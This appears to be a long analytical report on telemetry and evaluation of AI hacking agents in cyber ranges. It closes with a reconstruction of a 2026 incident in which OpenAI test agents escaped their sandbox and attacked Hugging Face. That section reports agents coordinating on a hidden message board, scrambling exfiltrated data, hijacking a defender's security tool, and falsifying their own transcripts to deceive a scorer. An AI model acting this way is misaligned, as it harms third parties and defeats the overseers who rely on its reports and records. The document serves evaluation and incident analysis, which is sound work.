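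The matching was difficult for events from Defender's attack surface reduction rules, which block specific risky actions. According to Microsoft's documentation, its search tool shows these events only once an hour for each unique process, with the time of the first event. If a rule blocks the same process at 14:03, 14:20 and 14:41, the analyst finds one record, stamped 14:03. Prinos and Brush examined two rules that the AI defenders often chose.

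| Rule | Relevant attacker actions | Times the rule fired | Blocks within 60 seconds of a matching action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop programs from stealing credentials out of Windows' login process | 370 | 55 | 0 |
| Stop programs started through two remote administration tools | 66 | 47 | 0 |

The median delays were between 8 and 24 minutes. An analyst who only matched events within one minute of each other would have found no sign that either rule had stopped the attacker, while a half-hour window would have matched many unrelated events.

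Throttling probably isn't the whole explanation. The first block in each hour keeps its own timestamp, so at least a few should have been recorded close to the actions that caused them. Harmless activity may have triggered the rules first.

The paper's evidence on this is inconsistent. In one passage, a Windows service host called svchost caused 38 of the credential rule's 55 events (69%) and Microsoft's cloud management software caused four (7%). The other 13 came from various sources, including the Windows command line and PowerShell, both of which attackers often use. In a later passage, the shares are 89% for svchost and 11% for the cloud software, and the paper concludes that every event was harmless. The first breakdown doesn't support that conclusion, because some of the 13 could have been real blocks. For the other rule, 19 of the 47 events involved processes that NodeZero had caused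 to start, so the attack evidently did trigger that rule.

To estimate how many interventions Defender failed to record, Prinos and Brush found 15 cases where NodeZero had delivered a program to a machine but something prevented it from running. In 13 of them, Defender had recorded a block on the same machine within five minutes either way. The headline finding that 13% of interventions were missing from Defender's telemetry is based on the other two. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 40%.

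Some of the 13 matches may also be coincidences. Defender automatically restricts accounts it flags as compromised, and one test produced 991 such events. Spread evenly over eight machines and two hours, that would be about one per minute on each machine, so nearly any ten-minute window would contain one. The true share of missing interventions could therefore be higher than 13%. It could also be lower if NodeZero misclassified an ordinary failure as an intervention.

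The automated system accounted for about 4,700 of the blocks recorded after the initial baseline tests, compared with 51 from the rules that the AI models had chosen. A simple count would have credited the models with blocks that Defender made by itself. The system's behaviour also changed during the study. Two baseline tests with the same settings, run two days apart, produced 111 and 991 restriction events. In early trials, alerts from previous attacks caused Defender to shut down later attacks before they produced much data, so the team began clearing alerts and other leftover state between runs. Evaluators who reset a range's machines should check that the security product's cloud service has been reset too.

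Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero and has a commercial interest in showing that defences have gaps. But they warn that a missing record isn't the same as a missed attack, and they found the throttling problem by checking their own figures. The paper gives the number of tests after the baselines as both 16 and 19; 16 fits its tables and the total of 20. The study covers one lab, one attacker and one product, so its delays and percentages may not apply elsewhere.

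Microsoft documents the throttling as part of the design, however, and other settings also reduce detail. Microsoft says Defender for Endpoint, part of the same product family, limits data collection to balance performance, and it offers summaries at one-hour intervals. These choices suit security staff who monitor thousands of machines. An evaluator who wants to reconstruct a run should keep a separate audit log and use the EDR records mainly to learn what the product detected.

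### What a match can prove

A process or connection key shared by a tool call and a host event is strong evidence that the agent caused the event. A match by time and text is weaker evidence, and a match by time alone is only a lead. Storing the reason for each match with the match helps later readers avoid mistaking a guess for a traced link.

Paired records can also show that an agent's report is wrong. If an agent claims that it took over a database server, but the server's log was working and neither it nor the packet capture contains a connection from any machine the agent controlled, the claim is almost certainly false. AgentCyberRange's marker files provide a similar check on the agent's claims. The grader looks for these files periodically during the run, so its checks also show roughly when the agent placed each one.

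The comparison can also reveal faults in the telemetry. If the transcript contains the text of the payroll file but the host log has no read of it, the logger missed an event or wasn't set to record it. An evaluator could count the calls whose output proves that something happened on a host, then count how many of them have a matching event. This would be a larger version of Prinos and Brush's 15-case test, and would measure how complete the telemetry is.

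Well-matched runs could also give other researchers labeled attack data. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* reports that many existing datasets, including a well-known one from DARPA, cover too few attack events or lack precise labels for them. The study therefore needed 25 new staged scenarios of attacks and harmless activity. A range run with call numbers in its process log would produce many of those labels automatically.

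A match between the transcript and the records doesn't establish why the agent acted, because the model could have written a plan that fits the events perfectly and still acted for another reason. A missing match doesn't show that nothing happened, either. If the agent starts a program on a machine whose logger has failed, and the program changes local files without using the network, the transcript will show only the launch and the telemetry will show nothing. Comparing the disk before and after the run might reveal which files changed, but not when or in what order.

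## Range experiments on intrusion paths and noisiness

Once analysts know which tool call caused which event, they can describe an agent's whole route and compare it with its routes in other runs. A list of the machines it reached is too crude for this, because it would show "file server" whether the agent logged in there as "backup" or as administrator, even though "backup" can do far less.

### Comparing the paths of repeated runs

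An analyst can describe an intrusion path as a graph. Each node is an account on a host, such as "backup" on the file server. Each edge is a successful step from an account the agent controlled to one it gained, labelled with the method and the step's place in the run. If the agent logs in to an account from one machine with a password it found on another, the graph needs edges to that account from the accounts it used on both machines.

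In the following invented example, an agent starts on the web server and has to reach a research database. It succeeds in all three runs, so its score would be the same each time.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server → "backup" on file server, by a reused password | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| "backup" → administrator on file server, by a software flaw | 2nd | 3rd | – |
| Web server → mail server, by a software flaw | 3rd | 1st | – |
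| Administrator on file server → database, by a stored key | 4th | 4th | – |
| "backup" on file server → database, by a password in a file | – | – | 2nd |

The overlap between two runs is the number of edges they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|.

Runs 1 and 2 share all four of their edges, so J = 1. Run 3 shares one edge with each of them, out of five distinct edges in each pair, so J = 0.2.

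To compare order, the analyst checks whether each pair of shared edges occurs in the same sequence in both runs. Runs 1 and 2 agree on four of six pairs. They differ on the other two because the agent broke into the mail server at a different point in each run. Some agreement is automatic, since the agent had to log in as "backup" before it could use that account to become administrator on the file server.

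The mail server was a dead end, because the agent took it over but gained nothing there that helped it reach the database. A backward trace from the database would leave it out, and without it runs 1 and 2 follow the same route in the same order. Analysts should still count dead ends, because they show how much the agent explored, and exploration can leave a lot of evidence. Failed attempts have no edge because they gain no account, so analysts need to count them separately.

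With more runs, the analyst can work out how often each edge occurs. The reused password appears in all three runs, so a defender would probably fix it first, although an agent without it might have found another way in.

These scores depend on how detailed the labels are. If a label names the exact exploit, two runs that attacked the same flaw with different code share no edge there. If the label is only "lateral movement", very different methods count as the same. The analyst should choose the level of detail before looking at the results. The scores also depend on the range's design. If the builders left only one workable route, every successful run has to use it, so a high overlap reveals little about the agent. Dead ends are more informative in such a range, especially one with many decoys.

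### Two agents and five measures of noise

Suppose agents A and B each have to log in to the file server. Agent A scans all 254 addresses on its part of the network, gets answers from 20, and then logs in on the first attempt with a password it already had. Agent B connects to two other machines, then tries 12 wrong passwords on the file server before one works. The range has a rule that fires after ten failed logins to one account, but no rule for scans.

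| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses contacted | 254 | 3 | A |
| Failed logins | 0 | 12 | B |
| Failed actions per success, counting network attempts | 234 ÷ 21 = 11.1 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | A |
| Failed actions per success, counting tool calls | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | B |
| Alerts during the run | 0 | 1 | B |
| Alerts after someone adds a rule for scans | 1 | 1 | Tie |

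Even when failed actions per success is the only measure, the ranking changes depending on what counts as an action. The packet capture contains 234 unanswered probes, but the transcript records them as one successful scan command. If agent B had used a password-guessing program instead of typing each guess, its 12 failures would also have counted as one successful call.

Comparisons of noisiness also need to account for time, because a scan of 254 addresses in ten seconds is easier to notice than the same scan spread over a day. An evaluator should therefore report each count per run and per hour, since a slow agent can leave more traces in total than a fast one but fewer per hour.

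Which of these measures to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Alerts under a fixed set of rules suit a test of whether a particular defender would have noticed the attack. Failed logins and addresses contacted suit a comparison between models because they don't depend on a vendor's rules. The test plan should specify the measure, since an evaluator who picks it after seeing the results can make either agent look quieter.

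### Why an empty network gives a poor baseline

The remaining measure, rarity, compares an agent's activity with what ordinary users do. Suppose an evaluator has recorded N hours of normal activity, and k of those hours contain something at least as extreme as what the agent did. A simple rarity score is

s = log₂((N + 2) / (k + 1)),

where the added constants keep the score finite when k is zero. Each extra point means that the activity is about half as common. Here are the scores for A's scan and B's failed logins on three invented networks, each with 1,000 recorded hours.

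| Network | Hours with such a scan | Hours with that many failed logins | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a regular inventory scan | 40 | 2 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Office where a broken script retries an old password | 0 | 60 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Range with no users | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Agent B is noisier in the first office and agent A is noisier in the second, though neither agent changed its behaviour. In the empty range, both get the highest possible score, and almost any other action would get it too. If the evaluator recorded the empty range for 10,000 hours, the longer recording alone would raise both scores to 13.3.

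An empty range can also make detection look too easy. If nobody else uses the file server, a rule that reports every login will catch the agent and never raise a false alarm, but in an office the same rule would be useless because it would also report every employee who logged in.

Simulated users help only if their behaviour is varied enough. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary activity in DARPA's exercises was much more repetitive than on real machines, which would make an agent stand out more. An evaluator could also score the same run against baselines from several real networks and report the range of results instead of one figure.

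### Running later rules over stored runs

An evaluator tests a detection rule written after the run by passing the stored packets through a program such as Suricata, and the host logs through a similar rule engine, with their original timestamps. The evaluator then notes which step of the intrusion path each alert belongs to, because a defender has time to act if the rule fires when the agent first enters the network, but not if it fires after the agent has copied the database.

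The same rules should also be run over the baseline. In the first office above, the new scan rule would catch agent A but also raise 40 alerts in 1,000 hours of normal activity, so staff might soon learn to ignore it.

Replaying a run can't show how the agent would have responded to being blocked. If a rule written after the run would have cut the agent's connection at step two, the recorded steps after that might never have happened. The agent might have given up or tried something else, as agents did in AgentCyberRange when antivirus software deleted their webshells. Replay also works badly for commercial products that do part of their analysis on the vendor's servers. A product that throttles its telemetry may not have kept the events that a new rule needs.

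A detection rule written from agent B's transcript will catch agent B, so catching it doesn't show whether the rule is any good. To find that out, the evaluator has to test the rule on runs that its author hasn't seen.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network with no intentionally planted route. AISI's earlier ranges had planted routes. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a small, weakly defended network.

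Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The Windows machines and accounts belong to three separately administered groups, for corporate use, management and research. Protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint security software.

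Each agent started on a Linux machine with network access but no account on the company's Windows systems. Its goal was to gain control of the research group by recovering the stored hash of the main administrator's password. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no guidance on how to reach the goal.

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
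| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These results are strong evidence that the two Astra models can get through this network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate on the range. By the same calculation, the model might still take a route that appeared in none of the 12 runs in up to about a quarter of future runs.

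The agents had a better starting position than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise connections from their own machine as ones from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers the agents to have effectively started with a foothold, and that the next version will test outside and inside starting points separately.

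The foothold wasn't enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed, so the rest of the network was still a real obstacle. But the result is much weaker evidence about breaking in from the internet than about moving through a network afterwards.

AISI has said in general terms that the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that this work drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography, and that AISI had never seen such behaviour in its ranges. Thesis9's summary covers run counts, times, costs and limitations, but not which hosts each run passed through, how many alerts the endpoint software raised, or what telemetry AISI stored.

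Those details would be especially useful for a range without a planted route. Its builders have no expected path to look up, so only records can show whether the 23 successful runs used one weakness or many. If they all used the same one, a single fix might have stopped them all. At the rates in the earlier storage budget, packets and host logs for a 15.4-hour run would take about 220 GB, which is practical to store even for dozens of runs.

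Zero Energy doesn't test stealth well, because the agents had little reason to be quiet. The endpoint software worked automatically, but no person or AI was watching for intrusions or responding to them. Alert counts from these runs would show how much noise the models make under those conditions, but the models might be able to make much less.

The network was unusual in having no real users, no cloud services and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate. AISI also turned off several Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well on nested virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Some paths that worked in Zero Energy might therefore fail on a company's machines, while a larger network would offer others.

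### Ranges with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) tested what happens when a second AI agent defends the network. The researchers first ran an attacking agent alone on several ranges, then repeated some scenarios with a defender that could fix weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

Without opposition, the attacker did well on some ranges but not all. On the commercial PRO Labs, it found all five flags in one network within 77 minutes and about half of the 27 flags in a larger one. On MHBench, an open-source range platform, it captured 67 of 164 flags across eight scenarios, with 60 minutes for each. It took over the Windows domain in every scenario the team tried from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs military and government exercises.

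For MHBench, the team tried three ways of placing the defender: one agent on a machine at a critical point in the network, a separate agent on every machine, and one agent on a management server with full access to all the other machines. The table shows the results for the best MHBench strategy and for two CYBER RANGES scenarios.

| Scenario | Attacker alone | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts | All flags | No flags |
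| MHBench, 30 hosts | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | 16 hosts | 0 hosts |
| Company network, Claude Opus 4.6 defending | 11 of 13 hosts | 45% fewer, or about 6 |
| Company network, alias2-mini defending | 11 of 13 hosts | 11 of 13 hosts |

The outcome measures are flags and fully compromised hosts, which don't show why an attack failed. An attacker would score zero whether the defender had fixed the vulnerability beforehand or had noticed the intrusion and cut off access. Only the second case depends on how noisy the attacker was. A path graph combined with the defender's log could distinguish the two cases, since the first attack would end with a failed exploit and the second with the attacker losing access to a host it had already entered.

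The last two rows also show that early detection doesn't guarantee a good defence. The smaller model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took as many hosts as it had without a defender. If noise is measured by time to detection, the attacker was ten times noisier against alias2-mini, although both defenders faced the same scenario. This score depends on both the attacker and the defender, so evaluators can use it to compare attackers only if the defender stays the same.

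An active defender also adds many log entries of its own. It changes passwords, edits firewall rules and logs in to many machines, all of which could resemble an attack. Anyone who wants to reconstruct such a run should number the defender's tool calls as well as the attacker's.

### Agents that imitate known hacking groups

Many of the same researchers later asked whether AI agents could pass for well-known state-linked hackers. Investigators often attribute an attack by comparing its techniques with those a group has used before. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the ATT&CK profiles of five groups: Russia's APT28, APT29 and APT44, China's APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group.

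They tested each imitation on a company network and a military one, with either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini as the defender. They ran one experiment for each combination, 20 in total. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. The ranges ran Wazuh, which collects logs and raises alerts, Velociraptor, which lets security staff inspect and control many machines, and Elasticsearch, which makes logs searchable. The defenders could review Wazuh's alerts, login records and network traffic.

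All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, compromising between two and 12 hosts. All ten on the military network failed or ended in a stalemate. If the network had made no difference, a split this clean would occur about once in 92,000 times. But the two networks differ in many ways, and the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

They also don't show that the defenders saved the military network. An earlier attacker needed about 48 cumulative hours to take over an undefended network of that kind, compared with four for the company network, so an attacker with five and a half hours might have failed there even without defenders. Balassone and colleagues think more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans well before the end. A few undefended runs with the same time limit would help settle the question.

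In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agent took over Velociraptor, the defender's own security tool, and used it to send commands to other machines. None of the group profiles mentioned this. It is the clearest example in these studies of a step that recurs across runs, but with only ten runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and every run used the same model on the same network. The step also makes reconstruction harder, because logs on the controlled machines may show an approved security tool starting each program, just as they would if the defender had sent the command.

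To measure how well an agent imitated its assigned group, the team calculated precision,

|O ∩ G| / |O|,

where O is the set of techniques the agent used and G is the set in the group's ATT&CK profile. For the ten successful attacks, precision was between 55% and 80%. Balassone and colleagues argue that an investigator could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that techniques are therefore becoming a poor basis for attribution.

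The precision figures only partly support that argument. Hacking groups share many techniques, so an agent might match several profiles at once. If 14 of an agent's 20 techniques are in the Lazarus profile, its precision is 70%, but if 13 of those 14 are also in APT28's profile, the match barely distinguishes Lazarus from APT28. Comparing every run with all five profiles, and with an attacker that has no assigned identity, would be more informative. Each combination was also run only once, so a difference between two imitations could be ordinary variation in the model's behavior.

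Precision also ignores the order of techniques and the hosts where the agent used them. Two attacks could use the same set of techniques but have no edge in common. Investigators with full paths might be able to tell apart groups whose lists of techniques look alike, though these experiments didn't test that.

The study measured stealth by how long the defender took to notice the attacker and what gave the attacker away. Runs without a detection have no detection time, so an analyst should record them as "more than five and a half hours" instead of leaving them out. An average over detected runs alone would omit the quietest attacks.

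Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. Staff from CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks, also worked on both studies. The researchers therefore have an interest in showing that defended ranges and smaller defensive models are useful, but they reported alias2-mini's failure on the company network in detail.

### Testing alerts on a working cloud platform

AISI has also run agents against a copy of its own research platform, a more realistic target than a network built to be attacked. The copy, described in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, was a staging system, where engineers try out changes before they reach users. It contained no real data, but its defences and detection systems exactly matched the live platform's.

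The test assumed an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine. Over two weeks, AISI staff had several models review the source code, probe the system autonomously, and work under a human who approved each action. The last two methods uncovered the same previously unknown misconfiguration, which let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps. One model found the attack for less than £150, and AISI has since fixed the problem.

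A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had a small sensor on each host, flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. The agent would have looked silent to an evaluator who kept only the basic system's alerts, even though the advanced system's alerts made it look fairly aggressive.

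AISI doesn't report the number of alerts, the share of the agent's actions that the better system flagged, or how many of the five steps came before the first alert. The study covers one platform and two products, so it can't show how often basic products miss this kind of activity.

Neither this exercise nor Zero Energy was designed to test whether people act on an alert. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently tested this at two real organisations. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that CISA's attack team got into both, but only the water organisation quickly isolated the affected machines. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the team used the same playbook at both sites and took over the whole Windows domain at each. Staff at the water organisation caught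 the first malicious program and disconnected three sets of machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, thousands of false alarms buried the real alerts and nobody responded. The attackers eventually read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

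## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was reconstructed

CISA's attackers could explain afterwards what they had done at each organisation. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, had no such explanation when its staff found an intruder in their production systems in July 2026. They also didn't know which AI model was behind the intrusion.

The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents from OpenAI. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require a working exploit of a particular flaw. OpenAI had turned off the usual cyber safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to its technical report of 26 August 2026, the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages OpenAI ran for them. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's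 production servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

### Logs from both ends of the attack

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 attacker actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed them from their own logs and from logs they found on a server that the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), quotes the report's summary at length.

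That server belonged to a third party, a customer of the cloud provider Modal, which had put it online to test submitted exploits. It required no login. The agents took it over on 9 July and launched the attack on Hugging Face from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the server.

They matched the entries to shell commands and submissions, because at first the agents could run only one command per submission. They then correlated these with logs from the machines that process uploaded datasets, from Hugging Face's API, and from its pods, the units in which its clusters run programs. The base had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, so command output travelled back through the API and through datasets that the agents used as drop boxes. One exchange could therefore leave entries at both ends.

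noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up the base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's clusters and spreading through them |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
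| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

These add up to 17,613, the total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. OpenAI dates the first extraction from Hugging Face's production servers to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The agents had already taken 4,914 actions, 28% of the total, on 9 and 10 July. Hugging Face's own logs could have shown little of those two days beyond requests to its public site, so without the logs from the base, the reconstruction would have started partway through the attack.

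Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, with an average of 2.8 actions each. It doesn't explain how it formed them in either the summary or the replay. A cluster might be one command repeated on several machines or a burst of different commands within a minute, and the total would depend heavily on which definition it used. The total therefore isn't a reliable count of distinct steps.

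The number of actions is unknown because Hugging Face recovered only part of the logs from the base, and the agents sent some traffic by other routes, such as a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. The recovered logs contained commands and results but not the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held.

Much of the recovered material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their messages into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and other secrets that Hugging Face eventually identified. Staff found the rest after reproducing the agents' key. They needed to find these secrets to know which ones to revoke, as well as to reconstruct the attack. Flow records would not have helped recover the secrets, but Hugging Face used them to rule out bulk copying from one of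 its internal databases.

### Why Hugging Face used an open model to read the logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first public notice of the intrusion, appeared on 16 July and described an analysis done largely by AI. Language model agents went through a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

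Hugging Face staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with open weights that anyone can download and run. They ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. Evaluators who study attack runs could face the same refusals, and could check in advance by giving their chosen model the records of an old run.

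Hugging Face reports how fast the analysis was but not how often the model was wrong. Some of the model's work is easy to check, such as finding a decryption key, because the right key turns scrambled data into readable text. A judgement that some activity was only a decoy is much harder to verify, and a mistake there could hide real damage. Benchmarks of AI analysts are a better guide to how often such mistakes happen.

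### How the two companies connected their investigations

When Hugging Face published its first notice, neither it nor OpenAI knew which model had carried out the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The activity came from a later set of attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that afternoon, but still had no reason to link it to Hugging Face.

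OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, about nine days after the agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers. The agents had stored files in someone else's account at an outside hosting service, and OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

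The companies matched their records using the credentials, the account and the server name, which were unusual strings that appeared in both sets. Matching by time would hardly have worked, because each company had far too much activity and neither knew where to look. The companies could also compare the strings without sharing their full logs. The comparison depended on one company asking the other, and OpenAI asked only because an alert about different activity had led its staff to the storage account.

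OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. By 29 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' traces, Ticong (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*. That day, Forlini (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with what OpenAI had released, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

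### How the account changed

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. It was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The new records changed the description of both the attacker and its aim.

| Date | Account | Attacker | Apparent aim |
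|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's first notice | An agent system running on an unknown model | Not given |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's timeline | One agent driven by several OpenAI models | To steal the test's solutions |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report | Agents from many separate test runs | To find the solutions |
| 26 August | METR's investigation | About 700 agents | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

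OpenAI's logs extended the reconstruction back to April. On 20 April, agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory. On 12 May, one left a note there asking other agents for a file it needed, and by late June agents were exchanging commands and credentials through a shared message board. The logs also show agents writing to Hugging Face accounts with exposed credentials on 26 May, more than six weeks before Hugging Face's timeline begins, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was part of the later attack. *The swarm that wasn't supposed to exist*, Chaos Labs' account of the Black Hat talk, reports that OpenAI reviewed seven billion logs.

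METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It received a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's first notice had mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, so its staff could see that the activity came from many places, but they couldn't see that hundreds of agents with different tasks were sharing their discoveries.

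No single transcript contains the whole intrusion path. On 10 July, an agent that called itself 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the message board. The next morning it found a way to make a Hugging Face server return data it shouldn't, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 was the first to run commands on the servers. In a graph of hosts and accounts, many agents would seem to hold credentials they had never found or stolen. The message board shows where those credentials came from, much as a transcript would for the invented "backup" password.

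The agents' messages also show that they hoped to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked from other runs stored at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had inferred from the intruder's searches that it wanted the solutions, and OpenAI describes the behaviour in much the same way. But METR found that the agents had little need for solutions. OpenAI had never seen any model solve 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and many agents given one of these had concluded that it was impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had also worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wanted to understand the scorer because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

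METR's explanation is the better supported of the two because METR's team could read the agents' messages to each other and what they wrote before acting. The files the agents took also fit this explanation. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the security company HiddenLayer's analysis of material the agents had left in public, describes stolen files from an earlier test run that included feedback from the run's verifier. It also describes a tool that searched for the name of the group behind the grading service. HiddenLayer did not think such files could establish motive.

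### False entries in the transcripts

Some of the agents tampered with their own records because they were worried about the scorer. They made transcripts show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

All the examples METR noticed were small tests, and the preparations for them were still visible in the transcripts. METR couldn't rule out larger changes, because those might be harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. That could be consistent with METR's finding if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Either way, METR's example shows that some of the transcripts given to investigators contained false output.

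An audit log that the agent can't reach would expose this kind of tampering, because it would contain the command that actually ran. The message board offered a partial check, since agents had announced and discussed the technique there. Messages on the board also survived container resets, which erased the agent's recent memory and the matching transcript entries.

METR also had trouble reading so much material. It used about $400,000 of model credits, relying mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and says its AI analysts were often unreliable. They missed the tampering by the agent that had founded the board. Their estimates of the share of agents interested in altering transcripts ranged from 20% to around 50%, depending on how strictly the model applied the definition. The researchers did not realise until their third visit that "PHASEONE", a word all over the board, was the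 name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had thought it meant a stage of a project.

### How far to trust the accounts

Hugging Face and OpenAI both had reasons to shape their accounts, since Hugging Face had let an intruder into its clusters and OpenAI's agents had committed the intrusion. METR was more independent, but OpenAI chose the dates it could examine, could remove non-public information from its report, and allowed it to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted model credits. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's report, which it hadn't seen before publication.

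The accounts agree on the main route and mostly on the dates, but differ on some details. noze, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents were running commands as administrator on their base from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, so the earlier time is probably right if that machine's clock was accurate.

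The accounts also differ on the source code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI says agents changed a private repository and proposed the change for review, and that the branch was then deleted without being merged. These accounts could both be true if Hugging Face reviewed only the final state of the code, where the deleted branch would no longer appear. A log of events would still show the change.

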